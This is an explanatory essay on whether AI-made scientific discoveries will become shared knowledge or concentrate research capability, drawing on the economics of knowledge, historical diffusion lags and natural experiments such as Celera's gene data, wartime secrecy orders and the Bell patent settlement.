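# Will AI's scientific discoveries become shared knowledge or concentrate capability in a few systems?

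## What is the difference between sharing discoveries and sharing the ability to make them?

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict the shapes of proteins, as with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, to propose new materials and to prove theorems. The most capable systems belong to a few companies. The discoveries these systems make could add to the knowledge that everyone can use, or they could mainly strengthen the companies. The outcome depends on both shared knowledge and research capability, which are easy to confuse. Shared knowledge consists of the results, methods and tools that anyone with the needed skill can find and build on. Research capability is the ability to produce new results, which requires models, computing power, data, laboratories and people.

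A company can share a discovery without sharing the ability to make it. In 2026, AI companies published proofs of long-open problems but kept control of the models that found them. Once a proof is published, mathematicians in any country can read it, check it and use it in their own proofs without access to the model.

### Knowledge as an economic good

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable, and *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the usual definitions. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. It is excludable if the owner can stop others from using it, by law or by technical means such as encryption. A sandwich is rival and excludable. A theorem is nonrival, and once it is published, nobody can stop others from using it.

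Romer contrasts a design for a new product with the ability to add. A design remains after its creator dies, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. The ability to add is tied to a particular person, who cannot be in two places at once, and it is lost when that person dies. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first.

A discovery costs the least per unit of output for whoever can use it on the largest scale, because it only has to be made once. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and builds a factory to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubled the hours spent on design and got a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times the storage with twice the inputs.

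Most useful knowledge is only partly excludable, meaning that its owner can prevent some uses of it but not others. In Romer's example, someone with a patent on a widget can stop others from making widgets, but cannot stop another inventor from studying the patent application and learning something that helps with a different product. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that people get from research they did not pay for.

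Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, had already worked out how such properties affect a market. If passing on information costs nothing, the best use of an existing discovery is to give it to everyone free, but then nobody earns anything by making discoveries. Discoveries are also hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. Any buyer who does pay can copy it for others. Patents and secrecy help the seller, but exactly to the extent that they help, they reduce the number of people who use the discovery.

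Arrow imagines elaborate tests that show a metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who later uses the metal for that purpose, the inventor whom the finding prompts to try chemically related metals, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could make all of them pay for the benefit. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research, and that the shortfall would be greatest for basic research because its results are used mainly in other research.

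The economist Richard Nelson had argued along similar lines in 1959 that firms do too little research because they weigh its cost against only the gains they can capture, which are smaller than the gains to society. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of this argument but said he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. By then, inventors held patents on purified proteins and isolated genes, and some had used those patents to keep competing researchers out. How easily others can be kept from using a finding depends on what courts and engineers make possible, and it can change.

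A 2004 review essay on the collection *Science Bought and Sold* criticized the underfunding argument, objecting that Arrow and Nelson compare markets with an ideal and never show that governments would come closer to it. The essay also took up the biochemist Terence Kealey's point that a firm has to employ front-line scientists of its own to profit from other people's front-line research. This second objection matters more for the sharing of discoveries, since it implies that a free text may be expensive to use. The economist Paul David partly answers it in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003). He writes that learning the differential calculus may be costly, but people who have learned it can go on using it at no further cost to themselves or anyone else. That seems right, but it leaves open how many people can afford to learn it in the first place.

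### Why academic scientists publish and firms often do not

If knowledge is so hard to sell, people need some other reason to produce it and give it away. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) looked for one in the "ethos" of science, the values and norms that scientists hold to be binding. One of these is common ownership, which Merton called "communism" (his quotation marks), under which discoverers keep the recognition for their findings but give up control of them. Merton wrote that scientific findings "are a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the community" (quoted in Hillmert, 2021, *Normative Structure of Social Science*).

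Recognition also makes the norm work in practice. Under the priority system, the reward goes to whoever first discloses a finding that other scientists accept as new and significant. David contrasts this with mining, where a second miner who brings up a ton of coal earns about as much as the first. A second paper that repeats the first earns its author very little, so scientists who want the credit have to publish quickly. A salary, which universities usually pay for teaching, protects them in years when they find nothing. But the system also gives competing researchers a reason to hide data and unfinished work until they can claim the result.

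Firms have different incentives. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguished science from technology by each community's goals, regardless of subject or degree of abstraction. Scientists add to a public stock of knowledge, while technologists seek private income from discoveries. On this account, the same experiment can be science in a university and technology in a company. A company may still publish to attract staff or customers or to build a reputation, but it must weigh those benefits against what its rivals would learn.

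The priority system also lets scientists take credit for some discoveries without revealing how they made them. The norms of open science cover methods as well as findings, and David notes that scientists trust results less when the methods are hidden. That distrust mostly doesn't apply to mathematical proofs, because readers can check each step without knowing how anyone found the proof. A company can therefore take full credit for a theorem while keeping the system that found it to itself. In an experimental science, the company would have to explain how it made its measurements, but perhaps not how its AI chose what to measure.

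### Result, method, system, inputs

Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule that kills a drug-resistant bacterium, and laboratory tests confirm it. The company that owns the system can share or withhold four things separately. The result is the molecule's structure and the test data. The method is how the team framed the problem, chose candidates for the system to score, and decided which ones to test. The system is the AI that did the scoring. The inputs are the computing power, data, laboratories and skilled people that the system depends on.

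An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Training and running a model both take compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer may sell access over the internet and keep the weights private. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

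Model weights do not fit neatly into Romer's distinction between rival and nonrival goods. They do work that used to require a trained person, but they are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. This makes the skill nonrival, while the chips remain rival because computing time used by one team is unavailable to others. Great chemists were scarce because nobody could copy them, not because anyone chose to restrict access to them. A frontier model can be copied, so when outsiders cannot use one, either its owner has chosen to withhold it or limit access, or the outsiders lack the compute or money to run it.

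Selling access also avoids the problem that Arrow described. Customers can try a model, judge its value to them and pay for its answers without receiving the weights. A rival can copy some of the model's ability by training its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. Even so, a company can keep a system while repeatedly selling its use, which it could hardly do with a theorem.

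The inputs may be the hardest of the four to share. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect "AI scientists", agents that form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research with little human supervision, to push the cost of a new hypothesis towards zero. The bottleneck would then be the money and equipment for testing. Computers can already predict millions of crystal structures, but someone still has to make the crystals. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that AI for science already demands computing resources, specialised datasets and mixed expertise that few institutions can match. If both papers are right, a small university with access to an open-weight frontier model would still lack much of what it needs to make discoveries, and a company with an excellent model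 but no laboratory would struggle to test its hypotheses.

Results can be public or private, whether many groups or only a few could have produced them, so there are four possible combinations. None of the examples below needs AI.

| | Many capable groups | Few capable groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Public results** | Botanists at hundreds of institutions describe new plant species in journals | Physicists publish what they find at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that no other laboratory can match |
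| **Private results** | Oil companies survey the seabed with similar equipment, and each keeps its own maps | An intelligence agency breaks a cipher with purpose-built machines and tells no one |

A published proof from an internal model belongs in the same cell as the collider, but control over the research is very different. Thousands of physicists from many countries work on the collider's experiments and help decide what to look for, while a company alone decides which problems its internal model is used for and can stop publishing the results at any time. Groups with open-weight models and enough compute could be in either cell on the left, depending on what they choose to publish.

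### One hundred discoveries from fifty groups, or from one

We can roughly quantify this difference with Romer's model. In the model, the discoveries researchers make in a year equal δ × H × A, where A is the stock of existing knowledge, H is the amount of trained human ability used in research, and δ is a constant for how productive that ability is. Romer assumes that every researcher has free access to all of A.

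Suppose a field has 1,000 known results, and researchers discover and publish 100 more in a year. In one version of the field, fifty groups make two discoveries each. In the other, a single laboratory makes all 100, and nobody else can produce results of this kind. Both versions end the year with 1,100 published results, and a reader could not tell from those results which version they came from. The added knowledge makes everyone who can do the research 10% more productive, so the next year the fifty groups make 2.2 discoveries each and the single laboratory makes 110. The totals are again equal, but in the second version people outside the laboratory still make no discoveries.

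Now suppose that, while the two fields' public records still look identical, one research team in each field stops publishing for five years but keeps reading what others publish. In the field with fifty groups, this makes little difference. The public stock reaches about 1,756 discoveries instead of 1,772, and the silent group knows about 13 that the others do not. In the other field, the public stock stays at 1,100 while the laboratory's private stock grows to about 1,772, a lead of more than 670.

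The totals are equal because the formula adds up research ability without regard to who has it, but real research may not work that way. Arrow thought it important to start with a wide variety of studies, because early on nobody knows which line will succeed. Nelson holds that rapid progress needs many minds with competing ideas. However, fifty groups racing for priority will sometimes duplicate work, which one laboratory could avoid. The total could therefore be higher or lower with fifty groups than with one laboratory, but the dependence on one publisher remains either way.

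AI affects the productivity term in the formula. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, use an equation of the same form, with the number of scientists in place of H, and split productivity into four factors that multiply together: posing questions, generating ideas, designing what to test, and testing. A system that triples any one factor triples a team's output, so two teams with equal staff and access to the same published research can differ threefold because one has the better model. A team that cannot run tests produces nothing, however many ideas it has.

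### Lag, breadth of access and share of the gains

We can compare real cases using three measures. The first is lag, the time between the first holder having a result or a capability and others having it. The lag for a result can be very different from the lag for the capability behind it. A proof may reach everyone on the day its owner posts it, while outsiders take months or years to match a model that can find such proofs.

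Breadth of access means who can use something once it is available, and on what terms. A model that anyone can query for a fee is broadly accessible in one sense, but its owner can raise the price, forbid certain uses or reserve a stronger version for its own staff.

The third measure is the share of the gains, or who gets the money, health or power that a discovery brings. It can differ from the other two. If the company with the new antibiotic patents the molecule and publishes its structure the same week, chemists everywhere can learn from it immediately, but only the company decides who may sell the drug and at what price.

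## How fast did earlier discoveries and technologies spread?

Economists have measured how quickly innovations spread since at least 1957, when Zvi Griliches plotted the adoption of hybrid corn across American states. Farmers adopted it slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few were left to switch. Estimates of the lag in later studies range from about a year to more than a century, partly because the studies time different events. For example, a firm may know how a rival's product works long before it can make one, and a country may get its first telephones decades before most households have one.

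### Reaching rival firms

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how soon technical information leaked to competitors. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. Secrecy seems to have gained firms little time, even for processes, which run inside a firm's own plant and can't be bought and taken apart by competitors.

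Copying a new product takes longer than learning about it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, which covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. It compared the money and time the innovator spent on each product with what an imitator spent to launch a competing version, counting everything from applied research to the factory and marketing. On average, the imitator spent 65% as much money and 70% as much time. If the original took three years to bring to market, a rival would need a little over two years from the day it started work.

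These averages are rough. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the innovators supplied estimates. For about half of all the products, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. Copying cost at least as much as inventing for about one product in seven, often because the innovator had know-how from related work that no patent disclosed. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

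New production techniques took longer still to spread through an industry. Mansfield found that in American coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, an important new technique, such as the continuous mining machine or the wide strip mill, generally took more than ten years from its first commercial use to reach all the major firms. Large steel companies had very likely heard of the strip mill, but they had to buy expensive equipment to use it. The firms that expected to gain most tended to adopt new techniques first.

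Technology spread faster within multinational companies over the 1960s and 1970s. The share of technologies less than five years old among those US multinationals passed to subsidiaries in developed countries rose from about 27% in 1960–68 to about 75% in 1969–78.

### From scientific papers to industry

Academic findings start further from commercial use. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, Adams (1990) measured accumulated academic science and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. Knowledge made a major contribution, but only about 20 years after the research appeared. The delay was about 10 years for academic technology (fields such as engineering) and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

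Studies that count citations find much shorter delays. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan measured speed by the most common lag in citations to scientific papers. The lag was about three years both between universities and between firms and universities, and 3.3 years between firms. Technology took 4.8 years to pass between the same firms. Caballero and Jaffe used patent citations and estimated that knowledge takes only one to two years to diffuse on average.

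These figures are compatible with a 20-year lag in productivity. A researcher can cite a paper soon after reading it, but industry-wide productivity rises only after someone has turned the finding into a product or process and enough factories have adopted it. Patenting is an intermediate step, and the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency WIPO, finds that scientific articles take ten years on average to receive their first citation in a patent.

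Some academic research reaches products sooner. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, surveyed 76 major American firms about which of their innovations had depended on academic research from the previous 15 years. Without that research, the firms would have developed about 11% of their new products and 9% of their new processes only after a substantial delay, or not at all.

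### Do ideas stay close to home?

Economists use patents' citations of earlier patents to trace who learned from whom, although this method is imperfect because patent examiners add some of the citations. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) used citations to test whether ideas stay near the place where they arise. Simply counting local citations would be misleading, because inventors in the same field often cluster. A car patent from Detroit may cite others from Detroit just because many car patents come from there.

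They therefore paired each citing patent with a control, a patent of similar date and technical class that did not cite the original, and compared how often the two groups came from the same place as the original. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same country, the same state and especially the same metropolitan area, although the effect faded over time.

When Thompson and Fox-Kean repeated the exercise in 2005 with controls from much narrower technical classes, the effect within the United States disappeared. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, applied both methods to far larger samples, with 38,000 to 81,000 original patents in each cohort, compared with Thompson and Fox-Kean's 2,724. They also found no effect within the country for patents granted in 1976 when they used the narrowest classes, but for patents granted in 1986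 and later, the effect was clear under every method and kept growing.

WIPO is more optimistic about distance, finding that international citations took 12% longer to appear than domestic ones in 1988 but that the difference had essentially disappeared by 2020. Both findings can be true because WIPO measures how long citations take, while Kwon and colleagues measure how many are local. Inventors abroad may now pick up an idea as quickly as those nearby, even though nearby inventors still account for more of its use than chance would predict.

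Countries also differ in how soon they build on their own inventions. By WIPO's count, India takes 11 years on average to reuse one of its own breakthrough inventions, and the United States takes three. Size probably explains part of this difference, since a country with more inventors will reuse any given idea sooner.

### Arriving in a country and being used there

A country's adoption lag is usually the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its first use in that country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

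Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date of arrival from the amount of use. Suppose we plot telephone lines relative to gross domestic product (GDP), on a logarithmic scale, for many countries over time. The curves have roughly the same shape but sit in different positions. If telephones arrived late in a country, its curve lies further to the right. If the country uses few telephones for an economy of its size, its curve lies lower. Leaving out some terms, the curve is:

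log(use / GDP) = a + b·t + c·log(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, D is the country's adoption lag, and a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. The constants b and c set the common shape. A long lag matters less as the decades pass because the logarithm flattens, but a low value of a lowers the curve permanently.

Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so arrival dates converged, but the gap in intensity of use widened. A technology can therefore reach every country while many people still do without it. The 47% figure already adjusts for differences in income, so it understates the gap in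 use per person. A country with a tenth of a Western country's income per person and 47% of its intensity of use would have only about a twentieth as many telephones per person.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of non-Western countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in the spread of technology reproduced about 75% of the increase in this ratio. The late arrival of technologies in non-Western countries contributed much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower use of them accounted for the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why poor countries used technologies less.

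Countries that lag in using a technology tend to catch up. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps in use close by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. Gaps closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. But countries that ranked high in one technology tended to rank high in others, so each new technology started with mostly the same countries ahead.

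*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks. The table gives some of its estimates, with the intensity figures converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
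| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Fink and colleagues find that the gap in use widened for technologies from before 1990 and has been closing for later ones. WIPO takes this as a sign that digital technologies offer poorer countries a better chance to catch up. But the evidence is thin. The only post-1990 technologies in the data are the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and the measure is the number of people living within reach of a network, whether or not they have a phone or can pay for data. Adjusting for income probably also helps push the 4G figure above 100%, because a network that covers nearly everyone in a poor country provides a lot of coverage relative to the size of the economy. The internet and personal computers, at half the intensity or less, fit the older pattern much better.

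Generative AI shows the same difference between arrival and use. According to WIPO, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, because it ran on the existing internet. Yet a 2025 World Bank paper, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, found that high-income countries were pulling well ahead in use.

### Leading firms and the rest

National averages hide differences between firms, and some economists think that techniques now spread more slowly from the best firms to the others. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016) used company accounts from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by nearly 3% a year at the frontier and by less than 1% a year elsewhere, and the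 gap widened even more in services. The same companies did not necessarily pull away throughout, because membership of the top 5% changes from year to year. Differences in equipment and pricing power explained only part of the gap, so the three economists suspected that technology was spreading less readily.

Akcigit and Ates (2021), in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, came to a similar view from trends in the United States, where start-ups had become rarer and markets more concentrated. In their model, lagging firms can catch up by inventing something or by learning from the leader. If learning gets harder, leaders pull away and newcomers have less reason to enter, which puts less pressure on leaders to innovate. In later work, they compared this explanation with lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher entry costs,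 and found that weaker learning fitted the trends best.

The evidence for the gap between firms is stronger than the evidence that slower learning caused it. Akcigit and Ates infer the slowdown in learning mainly from its supposed effects, although they also point to the growing share of patents held by the largest patent owners. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022), in *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, trace much of the fall in start-ups to slower growth of the labour force. De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, points to software and similar investments, which have a high upfront cost but make each unit cheaper to produce. On that view, a smaller rival may understand exactly what the leader does and still not sell enough to recover the investment.

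Patent citations give mixed evidence on whether the spread of knowledge has slowed. Kwon and colleagues find that citations have become more local, which is consistent with a slowdown, but WIPO finds that the average wait for a first citation from abroad has halved in fifty years. If anything has slowed, it is more likely firms' ability to use what they learn than the speed at which they hear about it.

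### Software that improves within months

Most of these lags are for physical goods, and software avoids some causes of delay. A steel company had to build a strip mill before it could benefit from one, whereas anyone with an internet connection can try a new AI model on the day its developer offers access. The decade that heavy industry needed is therefore a poor guide to how soon people will start using AI. The 20-year lag Adams found between research and its effect on productivity may be more relevant, since firms still have to develop products and reorganise work around a discovery, even if they hear of it quickly.

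The historical samples also provide little evidence about a system that its owner withholds. Comin and his co-authors mostly study major technologies that both rich and poor countries eventually adopted, so their average lags leave out anything that never spread. Mansfield's 48 products were all on the market, where a rival could buy one and examine it, but outsiders cannot buy an internal AI model. Going by Mansfield's survey of leaks, competitors might still learn roughly how the model works within a year or so, but they would not have its weights.

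How far a follower trails the leader in performance depends on how fast the technology is improving as well as on the lag in years. If a technique improves by 3% a year, a firm one year behind has about 97% of the leader's performance, but if performance doubles every six months, that firm has only a quarter of it.

Whether a rival keeps up depends on how long copying takes compared with inventing. Suppose the rival starts copying each version on the day it launches, and every new version takes the leader as long as the last. At Mansfield's average ratio of imitation time to innovation time, 0.70, the rival finishes its copy before the next version comes out and never falls more than one version behind. But for some of the products he studied, imitation took longer than innovation. At that pace, a rival that had to copy each version in turn would fall further behind with each one.

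## What happened when access to a discovery was closed or opened?

Owners tend to restrict the discoveries they expect to be valuable, so comparing restricted discoveries with freely available ones can mislead. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an event such as a war or lawsuit changes access to some discoveries but not to similar ones, for reasons that have little to do with how promising each one is. If later work on the two groups diverges, the change in access is the likely cause. Economists usually compare the amount of follow-on research, meaning later work that builds on a discovery, which they count in papers, patents or citations.

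### Celera's hold on gene sequences

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each new DNA sequence on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started its own sequencing in 1999 and published a draft genome in February 2001. Celera used contracts to control the genes that were in its draft but not yet in the public data. Anyone could view them after agreeing not to sell the data or pass it on, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, and firms that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. Celera's customers knew that the public project would sequence all of these genes again by 2003, after which anyone could use them freely.

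In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others that entered the public data in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap arose because the public project had gone first for genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers each gene had attracted before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 publications per gene. She also followed individual genes over time and found that publications rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed higher.

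Williams's last comparison was probably the cleanest, because it used only Celera genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes had to wait the extra year. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but by 2009 scientists had still linked fewer of the genes freed in 2003 to a trait or disease. This is consistent with the extra year of control causing a permanent loss of one year's research. Overall, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced follow-on research and product development by 20–30%.

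Surprisingly, academic papers suffered even though academics could use the data for free. Williams suggests that this was because the terms were unclear. One scientist told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had a different problem, because they had to tell Celera their ideas when asking for a licence, and Celera developed products of its own. Celera could therefore learn a buyer's ideas, which is the reverse of the problem Arrow described, in which buyers learn the seller's information without paying. The study's main weakness is that scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than these figures suggest.

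### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War split most of the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from the Central countries until 1926 and kept them out of most international conferences.

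World War I disrupted everyone's work, so Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists by where they had got their ideas before 1914. American biochemists had made 32% of their citations to leading research to work from what became the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Scientists who had relied heavily on the enemy camp's best work also lost almost all of their already small chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination.

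Losing access to the other camp's research reduced output about twice as much for scientists who had relied on its most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on its top 3%. The drop in papers published was also 5 to 15 times as large for scientists whose productivity was above the median for their field as for those below it.

One weakness of this evidence is that the war could have hurt some fields more than others for reasons unrelated to access. Iaria and his colleagues adjusted for each country's war deaths, left out chemists because many had worked on weapons, and used 6,500 obituaries to check that the affected scientists had not died at a higher rate. They also found a similar decline within the United States, where there was no fighting. These checks make a loss of access the most likely explanation. But journals, letters, visits and conferences all broke off together, so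 we do not know how much harm slow journals alone would have done.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 those who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted most of those still in force on 30 November 1945.

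Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents of the same year and type. Simply comparing secret patents with others would therefore make secrecy look beneficial, so *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses differences in how long the secrecy lasted. Secrecy orders delayed patent applications from 1940 by about two and a half years on average, but had almost no effect on the timing of those from 1945. According to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a Washington think tank, an earlier draft of Gross's paper found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940.

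Gross also looked for new chemical terms from wartime patents in the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

The effect on the inventors lasted longer. Firms that had received many orders in a field were less likely to patent in it until at least 1960. This was mainly true of small firms and those without government research contracts. Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they probably invented less, because large firms could have relied on trade secrets more easily but changed their behaviour less than small firms did. The orders did keep inventions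 secret, since new terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war.

### Patents that governments forced open

The First World War cut American scientists off from German journals but gave American firms access to German patents. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the United States licensed German-owned inventions to American firms without the owners' consent. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared nearly 130,000 inventions across areas of chemistry that the policy affected to different degrees, and estimated that it raised American invention by 20%. Iaria and colleagues describe the result as an increase in patenting in the 1930s, more than a decade after the war. American chemists probably needed that time to learn to make the products and then improve on them.

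The war also interrupted imports of German chemicals, which gave American firms a reason to work on them with or without licences. If shortages were worst in the areas with the most licences, the 20% estimate is too high.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany, even though German inventors might have been expected to abandon areas where they had lost control of their patents. The researchers think the true effect may be larger, because the areas with licences had worse prospects to begin with.

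The largest American example came in 1956, when the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust lawsuit. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement let Bell keep its monopoly but required it to license all its existing patents without royalties. Many of these patents covered inventions from its research arm, Bell Labs, that had uses outside telephones.

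*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared follow-on inventions based on Bell's patents, which had become free to use, with those based on closely matched patents from other owners. The 2017 working paper estimated that follow-on inventions increased by 17%, which Watzinger and colleagues attributed mainly to young and small companies. The increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. A new telephone equipment company could use Bell's patents for free, but it would have had to sell in a market Bell still controlled. The comparison would overstate the effect if Bell's patents happened to be in areas that were about to grow quickly anyway, and matching can only partly rule this out.

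### Mice, cell cultures and steam engines

Biologists often need a physical material as well as the paper that describes it. In the 1990s, DuPont held rights over certain types of genetically engineered mice. Late in the decade, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made the mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements.

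Williams, citing a 2008 draft, reports that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20–40% compared with papers on the other mice. New researchers began to use the mice and took the work in more varied directions, a benefit that a count of papers alone would miss. The estimate is reliable only if interest in the two groups of mice would otherwise have moved in parallel, but scientists may already have been turning to one type.

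Biological resource centres make access easier by storing materials such as cell cultures and supplying them to any qualified laboratory. Important materials are more likely to end up in these centres, so Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied materials that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their importance. They found that a material's arrival at a centre increased the research that built on it. Some of the increase may come from researchers' greater trust in the samples, because the centres also certify what they supply.

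Competitors in the Cornish mining district of England chose openness themselves, whereas in all the cases above somebody outside the research changed the rules. James Watt's 1769 patent on a much more efficient steam engine lasted until 1800. Cornish mine owners, who used steam engines to pump out water, resented what he charged, and some ran illegal copies. P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines* recounts that after the patent expired, few of the engineers there patented their own improvements. From 1811 they could read about one another's engines in a regular publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*.

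The economist Robert Allen had called this kind of sharing between rivals "collective invention", and Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that it was a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation. But we have no comparable mining region where engineers kept their designs secret, so we cannot say how much faster sharing made engines improve. Sharing was also cheap for the mine owners, who earned their money from ore and probably lost little when a neighbour had a better pump. A company that sells access to an AI model is closer to Watt's position than to theirs, because it would be giving away its product.

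### Gene patents that made little difference

The best evidence that restrictions can be harmless comes from the same field as the Celera study. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes were more valuable than others even before they were patented, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would again have been misleading.

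Sampat and Williams used two methods to separate the effect of a gene patent from the promise of the gene itself. One relied on differences between patent examiners, as Ouellette (2015) explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others. If the choice of examiner has nothing to do with a gene's promise, then genes that go to lenient examiners are more likely to be patented by chance, much as in a lottery. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on work.

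This is consistent with the Celera result because the restrictions were different. A patent discloses the invention, while Celera's users had to accept a contract before they could see the data. Williams also cites surveys in which academic biologists changed their projects because they could not get materials, data or software. Whether researchers can get what they need seems to matter more than whether somebody has a legal claim to it.

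That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bell settlement changed only legal rights and still increased follow-on invention. Perhaps companies take patents more seriously than university laboratories do, because patent owners have more to gain from suing companies. The average effect can also be near zero even if a few patents are harmful, such as those Nelson said owners had used to keep competing researchers out.

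### Does exclusivity pay for discoveries?

Most of these studies examine what others did with a discovery after it was made. Exclusive control could still be worthwhile if the prospect of profit led people to make discoveries sooner, or to make ones that nobody would otherwise have made. Celera may be an example. The public project had planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the project moved its target to 2003 and added an early draft, and many observers credited Celera with the change. Some of the genes that Celera restricted may therefore have become free to everyone sooner than if the company had never existed.

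Williams's estimate of a 20–30% loss takes Celera's entry as given. She suggests a government could have had both benefits by paying Celera a lump sum and releasing the genes at once. This would work as a general policy only if companies expected such payments before they began their research and someone decided how much each discovery was worth.

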